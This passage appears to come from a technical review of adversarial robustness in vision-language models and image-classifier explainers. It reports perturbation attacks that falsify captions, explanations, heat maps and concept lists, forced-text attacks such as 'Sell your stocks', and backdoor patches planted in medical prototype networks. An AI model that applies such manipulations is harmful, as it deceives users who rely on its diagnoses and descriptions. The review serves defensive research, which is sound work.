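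A caption counts as failed if a separate model, shown only the clean image, judges that the caption couldn't reasonably describe it. This avoids relying on a scoring model that the attack may have fooled. Four such judges agreed with one another about 90 percent of the time, though nobody compared their judgments with people's on a large scale.

The table also includes an experiment in which the same models had to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. All figures are percentages.

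| Model | Encoder | Failed captions | Failed captions, least effective of eight attacks | Wrong classes, clean | Wrong classes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 99.6 |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4 | 17.6 | 7.2 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3 | its own | 41.2 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own | 39.0 | 19.0 | 9.6 | 51.0 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6 | 17.6 | 28.4 | 84.0 |
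| Kimi-VL | its own | 33.2 | 17.4 | 13.4 | 54.6 |

We don't have a failure rate for captions of clean images, so some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes. The least effective attack gives a rough idea of how many. If we use its failure rate in place of the one for random noise in the inheritance rate formula, LLaVA's 55.4 percent becomes about 46 percent, and Kimi-VL's 33.2 percent becomes about 19 percent. The true correction is probably smaller, because even a weak attack causes some failures.

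In five of the six models, the class was wrong more often than the caption. That would fit partial inheritance, but we can't calculate an inheritance rate from the two columns because the classes and captions come from different sets of images. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny, which may make them easier to attack.

I would not put much weight on the difference between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA as evidence that the language model matters, because LLaVA's failure rate is surprisingly low. Mei and colleagues used VT-Attack, an older encoder attack, at 4/255 and reduced LLaVA's score on Flickr30k from 77.5 to 12.3. Zhang and colleagues used the same attack at 8/255, also on Flickr30k, and only 46.0 percent of LLaVA's captions failed. The released LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP ViT-L/14 made for larger images, so the attacked encoder may not have been exactly the one LLaVA used.

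LLaVA failed less often when Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbations on a different encoder. Its failure rate fell to 36.6 percent with a smaller CLIP and to 19.6 percent with DINOv2, which was trained without text. The DINOv2 rate was only slightly higher than that of the least effective attack.

Part of the reason may be that models give weight to different parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues compared the fifth of patches that CLIP weights most heavily with the fifth that LLaVA weights most heavily. The overlap, as a share of all the patches in either set, was 0.112. This is no better than chance, since two random fifths would overlap by 0.04/0.36, or 0.111. The regions that match the caption overlapped more, at 0.223.

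A separate encoder isn't reliable protection, however. Zhang and colleagues also computed perturbations on three versions of CLIP at once, randomly transforming the image in each round. They submitted the perturbed images to commercial models whose encoders they couldn't access. The captions failed for 80.0 percent of images with GPT-4o, 81.7 percent with GPT-5.4 and 66.8 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

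### Which encoder should the perturbation come from?

Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained encoder transfer more widely than those computed on an ordinary one. Mei and colleagues compared ordinary CLIP with TeCoA and FARE, two versions adversarially trained at 4/255. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the two LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the rest.

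| Perturbation computed on | LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| ordinary CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Perturbations made with the robust encoders do more damage than those made with ordinary CLIP, except when ordinary CLIP is the target. Its own perturbations hurt it most, though those from the robust encoders still do a lot of damage. Mei and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked ALBEF, a model that matches images with captions. Using the robust encoder FARE instead of CLIP as the source raised the attack's success rate from 16.58 to 35.35 percent when ALBEF had to find the caption for an image.

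Their explanation is that a robust encoder ignores small, superficial patterns, so an attack on it has to change something that other encoders also respond to. Feature measurements support this, since perturbations computed on FARE moved ordinary CLIP's patch tokens a long way, while those computed on ordinary CLIP hardly moved FARE's.

This affects any test of an explainer that has its own encoder. The inheritance rate describes one particular classifier, so the classifier-only attack has to use that classifier, even if its perturbations transfer poorly. If the classifier is an ordinary one, the explanations' survival is only weak evidence that the explainer is robust. In this table, Qwen-VL lost 5 percent of its score to ordinary CLIP's perturbations and 27 percent to FARE's, with the same budget. A second run with a robust source model would better show what an attacker could do without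 access to the explainer, and the researcher should report it separately.

It also complicates comparisons between classifiers. In an invented example, an attack fools an ordinary classifier on 950 of 1,000 images, and a separate explainer fails on 57 of those, or 6 percent. The same attack fools a robust classifier on only 500 images, but the explainer fails on 150 of them, or 30 percent. The robust classifier is much harder to fool, yet it has the higher inheritance rate, and more of its images end up with both a wrong class and a false explanation.

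### Correct boxes, false captions

An attack can change some of a model's outputs and leave others intact, even when the outputs are computed from the same features. In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) attacked DenseCap, which draws boxes around objects and then writes a caption for each box. Their main test paired images with target captions, and for 99.65 percent of the pairs, at least one of DenseCap's top five captions resembled the target. The boxes still fitted the objects. In one picture, DenseCap correctly located several plates but labeled each one "a window on a building".

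This is only a partial case, because Xu and colleagues computed the attack through the whole model, not just the encoder, and designed it to keep the boxes where they were. The finding about the boxes also comes from looking at examples, without a count. It shows that a perturbation can change the sentence without moving the boxes, but not that the boxes would stay in place under an attack that wasn't designed to preserve them.

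Their attacks on question-answering models did change the equivalent of the boxes, an attention map that shows how much weight the model gives each part of the image. When asked about the traffic sign in a clean street scene, two models focused on the stop sign. After the attack, they focused on a street sign and answered "one way". A user who checked the map would have found a wrong reason that was consistent with the wrong answer.

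The language side of these models partly resisted the attacks. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when the target answer suited the question. When it didn't, as with a number in reply to "what color", they succeeded only 7.8 percent of the time on one model and 4.6 percent on the other. An attacked explainer will probably also write sentences of the right kind with the wrong content, so a fluent, relevant sentence is not evidence that an attack has failed.

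### From captions to explanations

The closest case to an explained classification is a small medical test by Zhang and colleagues. They gave 100 chest X-rays to GPT-4.1 and asked for one of four diagnoses, followed by a description of the findings. Under attack, 61 percent of the diagnoses were wrong. They report no error rate for the clean X-rays, so the attack may not have caused some of those errors.

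In the example they print, the attack changed the diagnosis from lung opacity to COVID-19. The findings also changed, from widespread opacities with signs of consolidation to a "ground-glass" pattern without focal consolidation, and the stated confidence stayed high. Here a false explanation supports a wrong class, but they scored only the diagnoses, so we don't know whether this was typical.

None of these four studies gives a classifier's robust accuracy together with the failure rate of a sentence explainer attached to it. They also differ in how much they can tell us about each design:

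- *One encoder for answer and explanation*, as in NLX-GPT. The captioners and the X-ray test are most similar to this design, because one language model writes everything from one set of features.
- *Sentences from features and label*, as in Hendricks and colleagues' model. The early captioners resemble its feature route, but no captioner receives a label, so the combined effect of wrong features and a wrong label is untested.
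- *A hidden state*, as in CAuSE. The attacks on the class token are relevant, but the captioners didn't read the class token, and nobody had trained them to follow a classifier.
- *Described neurons*, as in Wojciechowski and colleagues' pipeline. The language model never sees the features, only a list of phrases, so the caption results don't carry over.
- *Phrases from a bank*, as in TEXTER and FaithTrace. These systems rank ready-made phrases instead of writing from features, and none of the attacks tested a ranking of that kind.

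## Can an explanation be broken while the prediction stands?

An explanation can be broken while the prediction stands. In the most complete test on a model that writes its explanations as sentences, edits to the image changed the explanation but not the predicted activity for up to 78 percent of the photographs. Similar attacks also work well on explanations that list concepts, but the evidence on heat maps is weaker.

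Robust accuracy can't reveal such failures, because an attack that leaves the class unchanged counts as a failed attack. A classifier could have a robust accuracy of 100 percent while its explainer's is zero. The inheritance rate also misses these failures, because it covers only images whose class the attack changed. Users who check only the class will miss them too, as Vadillo and colleagues note in their account of the four outcomes.

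### Same activity, different reason

Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro (2023), in *Black-Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations*, attacked NLX-GPT, which generates an answer and its explanation as one text from the features of a frozen CLIP encoder. In their study, the model names the activity in a photograph and gives a reason for its answer. The test photographs come from ACT-X, which gives each image an activity label and three human explanations. The attacks used only the 1,829 of 3,620 test images for which NLX-GPT named the right activity.

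In one attack, the attacker edits an image to change the activity the model predicts while keeping the explanation nearly the same. In the other, the attacker aims to change the explanation but not the predicted activity. Both attacks work without gradients, by repeatedly editing the image and checking the model's output.

To compare the original explanation e with the new one ê, a language model turns each into a vector v, and the similarity is

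$$Q=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\cos\big(v(e),v(\hat e)\big)+1\Big)$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Two sentences about a man with a backpack on a bridge, worded differently, score 0.97. One of them scores only 0.69 against a sentence about a man with a frisbee in a field. Eleven people rated 90 such pairs, and Baia and colleagues set the threshold at 0.85, because people found most pairs above it very similar. Pairs just below it still struck them as "somehow similar", so some of the explanations that count as different are only mildly so.

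One kind of edit recolours whole regions of the picture, but leaves people unchanged and keeps the colours of sky, water and vegetation within plausible ranges. The other applies photo filters, such as contrast, saturation and sharpness, to the whole image or to selected regions. Some versions of the filter attack must also keep the picture structurally similar to the original. The table gives success rates in percent.

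| Edits | Activity changed, explanation kept | Activity kept, explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 64.62 | 73.82 |
| Filters, whole image | 63.09 | 77.53 |
| Filters, selected regions | 51.33 | 67.47 |
| Filters, whole image, similarity required | 47.62 | 49.45 |
| Filters, selected regions, similarity required | 43.47 | 51.76 |

By construction, every success in the right-hand column has the right activity, so a test of accuracy alone would report no damage at all.

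The 67.47 percent is odd because, in that version, the filters changed only regions that the model's attention map marks as unimportant for the activity. Either the explanation draws on parts of the picture that the activity prediction doesn't, or the attention map doesn't reliably show what matters. Baia and colleagues suspect that the maps are noisy.

These rates aren't comparable with results at 4/255, because the edits can change a pixel by any amount. The edited pictures averaged 0.65 to 0.68 on an automatic measure of quality, compared with about 0.70 for the originals, but no people judged how natural the edited pictures look. An explanation can also change and still be true. A photograph of a hiker can support "he is wearing a backpack" and "he is on a mountain path" equally well, and a switch between the two might count as a success for the attacker.

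### When the attacker ignores the explanation

Baia and colleagues also ran the attacks targeting only the predicted activity. In a model with a single shared encoder, this is about as close as one can get to a classifier-only attack. With the filters, about 66 percent of the images whose predicted activity changed also got a different explanation.

When the colour edits targeted only the activity, they changed it for about 80 percent of the images. For 37.23 percent of all images, the activity changed but the explanation stayed similar. By subtraction, both changed for about 43 percent of all images, which is about 53 percent of those whose activity changed.

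These two numbers come closer to an inheritance rate for generated explanations than any of the captioning results do, but they aren't corrected for noise. If harmless edits of the same strength changed 30 percent of the explanations (an invented figure), correcting for that would lower the 66 percent to (0.66 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 51 percent. Baia and colleagues also checked whether the original activities were right, but not whether the original explanations were.

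When the search tried to change NLX-GPT's activity while preserving its explanation, it found a suitable edit for almost two thirds of all the images. This is a little surprising, because the explanation depends on the activity the model has just written, so a wrong activity should change the explanation too. Part of the result may be an artefact, since the model writes the activity in free text and any change of wording seems to count as a change of activity. A switch to a closely related activity could leave the old explanation acceptable.

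### Removing an object, or changing a word

In *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of answers to questions about images. The model they attacked resembles NLX-GPT and uses a distilled GPT-2 that takes CLIP features as input. They altered either the question or the image.

To alter the question, an existing tool replaces words with near-synonyms, and a filter rejects any new question whose meaning has drifted too far. When "Is this room clean?" becomes "Is this room neat?", the model still answers "yes", but its explanation is now "There is a toilet and a sink." The picture does show both, but that is no reason to call a room neat. Since the photograph and its CLIP features haven't changed, the fault must lie in the language model.

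On average, this attack had a modest effect. Compared with a baseline that only made one noun plural, it lowered BLEU-2 (overlap in single words and word pairs) by 4 percent on the VQA-X dataset and METEOR by 1.9 percent on the A-OKVQA dataset. These scores include explanations of wrong answers.

As a remedy, Yeh and colleagues have GPT-4o write a short statement of general knowledge for each question and add it to the input. For the bathroom question, GPT-4o defined cleanliness as the absence of dirt, dust or clutter, and the model's new explanation was that there is no dirt or clutter on the floor. Yeh and colleagues report that this reduces the inconsistencies, but they also fine-tuned the model on the longer inputs, so the extra training may account for part of the reduction. The statements can be irrelevant, as when a question about a dress led GPT-4o to mention the photograph of a dress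 that went viral in 2015. Yeh and colleagues tested the remedy only on altered questions, and there is no obvious reason why a definition of cleanliness would help against altered pixels.

The image attack removes an object that is mentioned in the explanation but not in the question or the answer, and fills the gap with a generated background. The right answer should therefore stay the same. The table covers only questions that the model still answered correctly. DR and SSP are older attacks that disturb the image's features.

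| Change to the image | Correctness of explanation, VQA-X | Right answers, VQA-X (%) | Correctness of explanation, A-OKVQA | Right answers, A-OKVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 3.03 | 74.1 | 3.09 | 36.8 |
| SSP | 2.98 | 72.6 | 3.00 | 38.7 |
| Object removed | 2.39 | 70.1 | 2.72 | 33.3 |

Removing an object damages the explanations most on both datasets, even though the answers are right. I would be cautious about this result because the comparison has no row for unaltered images, so the drop from normal performance is unknown. More importantly, the attack deletes something the explanation relies on, so a good explainer should change its explanation. If the scoring compares the new text with a human explanation of the original picture, it will penalise an explainer for correctly leaving out the removed object.

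In one example, the model is asked whether a colour photograph of a man on a hill is old. It answers "no" and gives the man's modern clothing as the reason. When the man and his clothing are removed from the photograph, the model still answers "no", but its explanation changes to "It is in black and white." This explanation is false, and if it were true, it would support answering "yes".

### Moving a heat map

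CLIP can produce a heat map without an additional explainer. It compares the vector for each image patch with the vector for a phrase and highlights the patches that match best. It predicts the class from the class token. The map and the prediction are therefore separate outputs of one encoder, so it should be possible to change one and keep the other.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, designed an attack called X-Shift to do this. If CLIP sees a bench, X-Shift may try to move the map toward "ground". It follows the gradient of a combined loss:

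$$L = L_{\text{map}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{patch}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{sharp}}$$

L_map pulls the best-matching patches toward "ground" and pushes the others away. L_class keeps the class token close to "bench". L_patch makes "ground" the best-matching phrase for each patch, and L_sharp concentrates the map in a few places.

The main measure is the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, as a share of all patches in either set. Across three sizes of CLIP, the overlap is 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. If both sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means that 62 percent of the top patches are unchanged, and an overlap of 0.87 means that 93 percent are. There is no comparison with random noise, so the Flickr30k result may reflect almost no effect. The measure is also defined on the map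 for the attacker's phrase, "ground", whereas a user who wonders why CLIP answered "bench" would look at the map for "bench".

It also isn't certain that X-Shift left the predictions unchanged. Babadi and Karimipour report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004, but their formula leaves out the scaling that CLIP normally applies before it computes probabilities. Without this scaling, all classes have similar probabilities, and a tiny change can reorder them. In their own comparison, ordinary attacks that changed the prediction moved the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. They also recorded directly whether the prediction changed in that comparison, and under X-Shift it didn't, but they tested only two pairs of phrases.

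The same comparison contradicts the abstract's claim that ordinary attacks on the prediction do not shift the map in the same way, even with a much larger budget.

| Attack | Budget | Overlap, airplane to ground | Overlap, cat to ground | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, toward a chosen class | 128/255 | 0.18 | 0.38 | changed |
| Single step, any wrong class | 128/255 | 0.20 | 0.06 | changed |
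| PGD, toward a chosen class | 128/255 | 0.15 | 0.13 | changed |
| PGD, any wrong class | 128/255 | 0.18 | 0.06 | changed |
| X-Shift | 4/255 | 0.23 | 0.50 | kept |

A lower overlap means a larger shift, so every ordinary attack moved the map further than X-Shift did, but those attacks didn't keep the prediction. Their larger shifts aren't good evidence of inheritance, because at 128/255 an attacker can turn any photograph into solid grey, and a heat map of a grey rectangle is bound to differ. Running the ordinary attacks at 4/255 would have been far more useful.

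X-Shift's test of the separate loss terms is inconclusive because the paper's text and table conflict. According to the text, the version without L_map hardly moves the map. According to the table, it moves the map the most, with an overlap of 0.72 compared with 0.79 for the full loss. The labels of two rows may have been swapped, but that would resolve the conflict on only two of the three measures. X-Shift shows a few cases in which the map moves while the prediction stands, but leaves open how often this happens and how far the map can move.

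### Erasing and adding concepts

A concept bottleneck ties its explanation to its prediction more tightly, because it computes the class from the concepts. An attacker can still change the explanation without changing the prediction, by changing concept scores in ways that cancel out. Suppose (with invented numbers) that "red belly" and "blue head" each have a raw score of 1 and a weight of 0.5 in the total for painted bunting. Lowering "red belly" to −1 reduces its probability to 27 percent, which takes it off the displayed list, and lowers the total by 1. Raising "blue head" to 3 restores the total, and the model still predicts painted bunting.

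Sinha and colleagues designed three attacks that leave the predicted class unchanged. *Erasure* removes concepts the model had listed, *introduction* adds concepts it hadn't, and *confounding* does both. They tested bottlenecks on handwritten digits, CUB birds and knee X-rays, using 500 random test images from each set and skipping those for which the predicted class was wrong or the concepts were mostly unreliable. The table gives the concepts erased or added, as a percentage of those originally listed, for two of Koh and colleagues' training methods.

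| Images | Erased, joint | Erased, sequential | Added, joint | Added, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 67 | 44 | 114 | 71 |
| Birds | 66 | 56 | 33 | 30 |
| Knee X-rays | 62 | 54 | not tested | not tested |

The contradiction is clear with the digits, because ten of their 12 concepts name the digit itself. When the concept "4" is erased for an image of a 4, the model still classifies the image as a 4 but marks that concept as absent.

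Erasure targets one concept at a time, with a new perturbation for each, so the 66 percent for birds doesn't mean that a single altered photograph loses two thirds of its concepts. Confounding better shows what one perturbation can do. On birds with joint training, the lists before and after confounding shared only 20 percent of their combined concepts, which means that a third of the original concepts remained if the lists were equally long.

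On X-rays, the model grades the severity of osteoarthritis, and an attack can sharply raise its score for bone spurs in the femur while the grade stays the same. Sinha and colleagues worry that a doctor might then prescribe medicine or even surgery for a problem that doesn't exist. (For X-rays, whose concepts are graded rather than present or absent, "erased" means that the value moved by more than 2.)

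Jointly trained models were more fragile than sequentially trained ones under erasure and introduction attacks, and the difference was clear for digits. Sinha and colleagues suggest that concepts trained together with the class pick up accidental correlations with it. The confounding attack on X-rays doesn't fit this pattern. It moved the concept values by an average of 1.06 with sequential training and 0.57 with joint training.

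The perturbations are large by the standards of ImageNet tests. The erasure attack takes up to 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it can change a pixel by up to 0.1, or about 26/255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the clipping in the algorithm implies. The other two attacks can change each pixel of a bird photograph by up to 0.2, or 51/255. The rates could be much lower at 4/255, a common limit in ImageNet tests.

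For comparison, Sinha and colleagues ran an ordinary adversarial attack that takes no account of the concepts. It erased only 4 percent of the concepts on digits, 1 percent on birds and none on X-rays. But in the printed algorithm, each run stops as soon as the class changes, whereas PGD would normally push further into the wrong class. The experiment therefore can't show that concepts inherit almost nothing from a fooled classifier. In the longer runs of the introduction test, the ordinary attack did more harm, leaving the bird model with only 77 percent of its original concepts.

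### Altered models instead of altered images

In all these experiments, the attacker changes the input but not the model. An attacker who controls the training or can modify the finished model has other options.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, studied prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples called prototypes. The comparison is also the explanation. For example, a bird is classified as a least auklet because its eye looks like the eye in a particular training photograph. ProtoViT, one such network, represents both the image and the prototypes as features from a vision transformer, and its last layer turns the similarities between them into class scores.

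The manipulation replaces each stored bird prototype with the piece of a car photograph whose features are most similar, and the model is then trained further. The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, on unaltered bird photographs with each of three encoders.

| Encoder | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes, simple replacement in training | Car prototypes, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 68.6 | 77.8 |
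| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 74.5 | 85.7 |

With the best encoder, the network loses only 1.5 points and now explains its bird classifications by the birds' resemblance to cars. The DeiT-Small version identifies a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembles a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

In a sense, this explanation is still faithful, since the network does compare the eye with the features of a headlight, but it is useless. The result shows that two image parts can be close in the encoder's features without sharing anything that would help a person understand the decision. The same problem would be much harder to see with real bird prototypes, because a person shown two similar-looking beaks will readily assume that the network compared beaks.

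Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, trained to detect malignant skin lesions and abnormal bone X-rays. They fine-tuned it so that a small patch in a corner of the image switches the diagnosis. In the *disguising* version, the diagnosis changes but the explanation stays close to the one for the clean image, as in the first of Baia and colleagues' two attacks. The explanation therefore doesn't point to the patch. In the *red herring* version, the explanation changes too and draws attention elsewhere. About 85 percent of the images with a patch got the switched diagnosis, while accuracy on clean images fell by up to five points.

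They argue that concept bottlenecks resist both manipulations better. Each concept has a name and human labels, so nobody can swap "blue head" for "headlight" unnoticed, and a user can compare the listed concepts with the picture. They didn't test this, and the argument applies only to altered models. The erasure results show that an attacker who alters the image can still falsify named concepts.

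These examples are not evidence about inherited fragility. The defect in the car prototypes requires no attack on the image, and the backdoors depend on a patch that the network was trained to respond to. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy against small perturbations could have either defect.

### One encoder behind both failures

When an altered image breaks an explanation but the classifier still predicts the right class, a wrong prediction can't have caused the failure. The explanation may still have inherited the failure from the encoder.

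In NLX-GPT, the picture reaches the language model only as CLIP features. If the explanation changes while the activity stays the same, word for word, the change must come from those features, unless the model chooses its words at random and the explanation would have varied anyway. An attack on the activity also works through the features, so the two success rates from Baia and colleagues describe two weaknesses that are exploited by the same route. The rates also show that the features can change in ways that affect the activity but not the explanation, and the reverse.

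In the earlier example with two features that both start at 1, the classifier-only attack changed the class, which needs a > 0, but not the explanation, which needs a + 2b > 0. Lowering a to 0.9 and b to −0.5 does the reverse. It brings a + 2b down to −0.1, so the explanation fails, but a stays positive, so the class doesn't change. Neither failure causes the other, but a better encoder could prevent both. If it let the attacker move each feature by only 0.5 instead of 1.5, a could fall no lower than 0.5 and a + 2b no lower than 1.5, so both outputs would be safe. Whether real encoders can be made to protect both in this way is an empirical question.

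Sometimes the explainer fails rather than the encoder, as the "neat" bathroom shows. An explainer can be so sensitive that harmless changes in its input make its explanation false. A researcher can identify which one failed by measuring how far the features moved. If an attacked grebe's features end up as far from the original ones as a typical gull's are, the encoder has failed. The explainer has failed if the explanation is false even though the features have hardly moved.

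To catch these cases, the measurement procedure also needs an attack that targets the explanation directly and must leave the predicted class unchanged. If this attack breaks 510 of the 680 explanations in the earlier invented example, and random noise breaks 27 without changing the class, the corrected rate is (0.75 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or 74 percent. That share of the explanations could fail without any drop in the classifier's accuracy.

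## Does a more robust encoder or classifier give more robust explanations?

A more robust encoder gives more robust captions and answers, but attacks can still degrade them severely. An attack at 4/255 cuts LLaVA's caption score by 97 percent with its original encoder, and by 60 percent with an adversarially trained encoder and everything else unchanged. Adversarially training a classifier usually makes its heat maps more robust too, though a robust classifier can still have a fragile heat map. None of these experiments tests sentences that explain a classifier's decision.

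The captioners in earlier experiments differed in their encoders, language models and training data, so any of these could explain why some were more robust than others. If a researcher replaces only the encoder and repeats the attack, any change in robustness must come from the encoder.

### TeCoA and FARE

For an encoder like CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes, the researcher has to choose which loss adversarial training should use.

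*TeCoA*, an earlier method by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues, uses a classification loss. It compares the features of the perturbed image with CLIP's text vectors t₁, t₂, … for the ImageNet classes, where y is the correct class:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(E(x+\delta),\,t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(E(x+\delta),\,t_k)}}$$

Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with this. The loss uses only ImageNet's classes, so training can distort features that matter for other subjects. It also doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector. If training scales the features (3, 4) to (30, 40), every cosine stays the same, but a language model that takes the features directly as input receives numbers ten times as large as those it was trained on.

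Their own method, *FARE*, needs no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, E₀, and trains the new encoder E to lower

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert E(x+\delta)-E_0(x)\rVert^2$$

The new encoder's features for the perturbed image should match the original encoder's features for the clean image. Because δ = 0 is one of the allowed perturbations, a low loss also keeps the features of clean images close to the original ones. The rest of the system can therefore use the new encoder without retraining, and zero-shot classification changes little. For example, if the original features have length 10 and the new ones lie within a distance of 1 from them, then by a theorem in the paper, no cosine similarity with a text vector changes by more than 0.2.

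Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-L/14 with both methods, each at training budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The number in names such as FARE-4 refers to this budget. Training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

FARE training applies its loss only to the class token, although LLaVA's language model also reads the patch tokens. Applying the loss to all the tokens brought no improvement in early experiments. Training that protects the features used for classification can therefore also protect features that only the language model uses.

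### The same language model with a new encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo without changing the projection layers or language models. For each combination, they computed new perturbations using gradients through the whole system, to attack the output text directly. They ran Auto-PGD for 100 iterations against each of several human captions or answers, set aside the images on which the model had already failed, and attacked the rest again with higher-precision arithmetic. For questions, they also tried to force particular wrong answers.

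The table gives the results for the smaller LLaVA. Captions have CIDEr scores, and answers have accuracy in percent.

| Task | Encoder | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Captions (COCO) | FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
| Captions (Flickr30k) | original CLIP | 77.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Captions (Flickr30k) | FARE-4 | 61.6 | 31.4 | 22.8 |
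| Answers about text in images (TextVQA) | original CLIP | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Answers about text in images (TextVQA) | FARE-4 | 27.6 | 15.8 | 10.9 |
| Answers to general questions (VQAv2) | original CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Answers to general questions (VQAv2) | FARE-4 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

The language model is the same with both encoders, so it can't be why the scores fall to almost zero with the original encoder. This is the most direct evidence so far that generated text inherits fragility from the encoder.

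Even with FARE-4, LLaVA loses 60 percent of its COCO score and more than half of its VQAv2 accuracy under attack at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues designed the attack to break the original models with a reasonable amount of computation, so a stronger attack might lower the robust models' scores further.

They also tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact texts, such as "Sell your stocks", on 25 images each. With the original encoder, this worked every time, even at 2/255. With FARE-4 or TeCoA-4, it never worked, even at 4/255 and with 10,000 rounds of attack. But an attack that fails to produce its target text can still make the caption false. Under attack, LLaVA with TeCoA-4 described two horses in the snow as "a black dog". Changing a red belly to a white one in an explanation is a much smaller change than forcing the output "Sell your stocks", so these perfect results probably don't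 carry over to explanations.

### Perturbations that transfer through a shared encoder

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA have different language models and connect them to the encoder in different ways, but when both use the original CLIP, perturbations computed on one also work on the other. Perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 25.5, and those computed on LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. An attacker who knows which encoder a system uses may not need access to its language model.

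When Schlarmann and colleagues gave the second model the FARE-4 encoder, the same perturbations had almost no effect. LLaVA scored 108.8 and OpenFlamingo 75.7, slightly above their clean scores of 102.4 and 74.1, though the clean scores cover all the test images and the others only 500. This is weak evidence of robustness, since perturbations made for ordinary CLIP rarely transfer to a robust encoder, as the VEAttack experiments also showed. The 40.9 from the direct attack better indicates what a determined attacker could do.

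### Which robust accuracy predicts robust captions?

The encoder with the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet does not give the most robust captions, so a robust classifier is not enough for robust text. The table compares the encoders as zero-shot classifiers and as part of LLaVA, all at 4/255. The last column is the caption score under attack as a share of the clean score.

| Encoder | Robust accuracy, ImageNet (%) | Robust accuracy, 13 other datasets (%) | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Share kept (%) |
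|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 3.1 | 3 |
| FARE-2 | 16.6 | 20.5 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 28 |
| TeCoA-2 | 37.3 | 27.0 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 31 |
| FARE-4 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 40 |
| TeCoA-4 | 44.3 | 31.9 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 40 |

TeCoA-2 has more than twice the robust accuracy of FARE-2 on ImageNet, but their caption scores under attack are almost the same. TeCoA-4 is also a more robust ImageNet classifier than FARE-4 (both were trained at 4/255), but its captions score lower with and without an attack.

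The share of the caption score kept matches robust accuracy on the 13 other datasets much better than it matches robust accuracy on ImageNet. TeCoA trained on ImageNet's labels, so part of its advantage on ImageNet may be specific to those classes. With only four robust encoders, the match could be a coincidence, but the pattern is similar for OpenFlamingo, where the shares are 25, 29, 31 and 32 percent in the same order. A developer who wants robust text should probably test the encoder on subjects outside its training labels.

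At 4/255, FARE and TeCoA both keep 40 percent of their clean score, so FARE's captions score higher than TeCoA's under attack because they score higher on clean images.

### The cost on clean images

Replacing CLIP with FARE-4 lowers LLaVA's clean COCO score by 11 percent and its VQAv2 accuracy by about six points. The loss is larger for tasks that need fine detail, such as answering questions about text in images, where accuracy falls by a quarter, from 37.1 to 27.6 percent.

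The same happens in zero-shot classification. Accuracy falls only from 74.9 to 70.4 percent on ImageNet, but from 79.2 to 58.1 percent on types of flower and from 77.9 to 63.8 percent on models of car. Explanations of bird identifications also depend on fine detail, such as the colour of a beak, so their quality could drop sharply too.

A robust encoder can also make the text less accurate when there is no attack. On POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there, LLaVA's F1 score was 84.5 with the original encoder, 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4. The measurement procedure starts with images that the system explains correctly, so it would miss this drop. Researchers therefore have to report the explanations' clean accuracy alongside their robust accuracy.

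FARE-2 keeps 95 percent of the clean COCO score, but its score under attack at 4/255 is about ten points below FARE-4's.

### Adversarial training on a larger scale

FARE briefly fine-tunes an existing CLIP encoder to make it more robust. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (June 2026) report much better results with encoders trained adversarially from the start on a very large collection of images and captions from the web. They argue that FARE is limited because it has to stay close to CLIP's original features.

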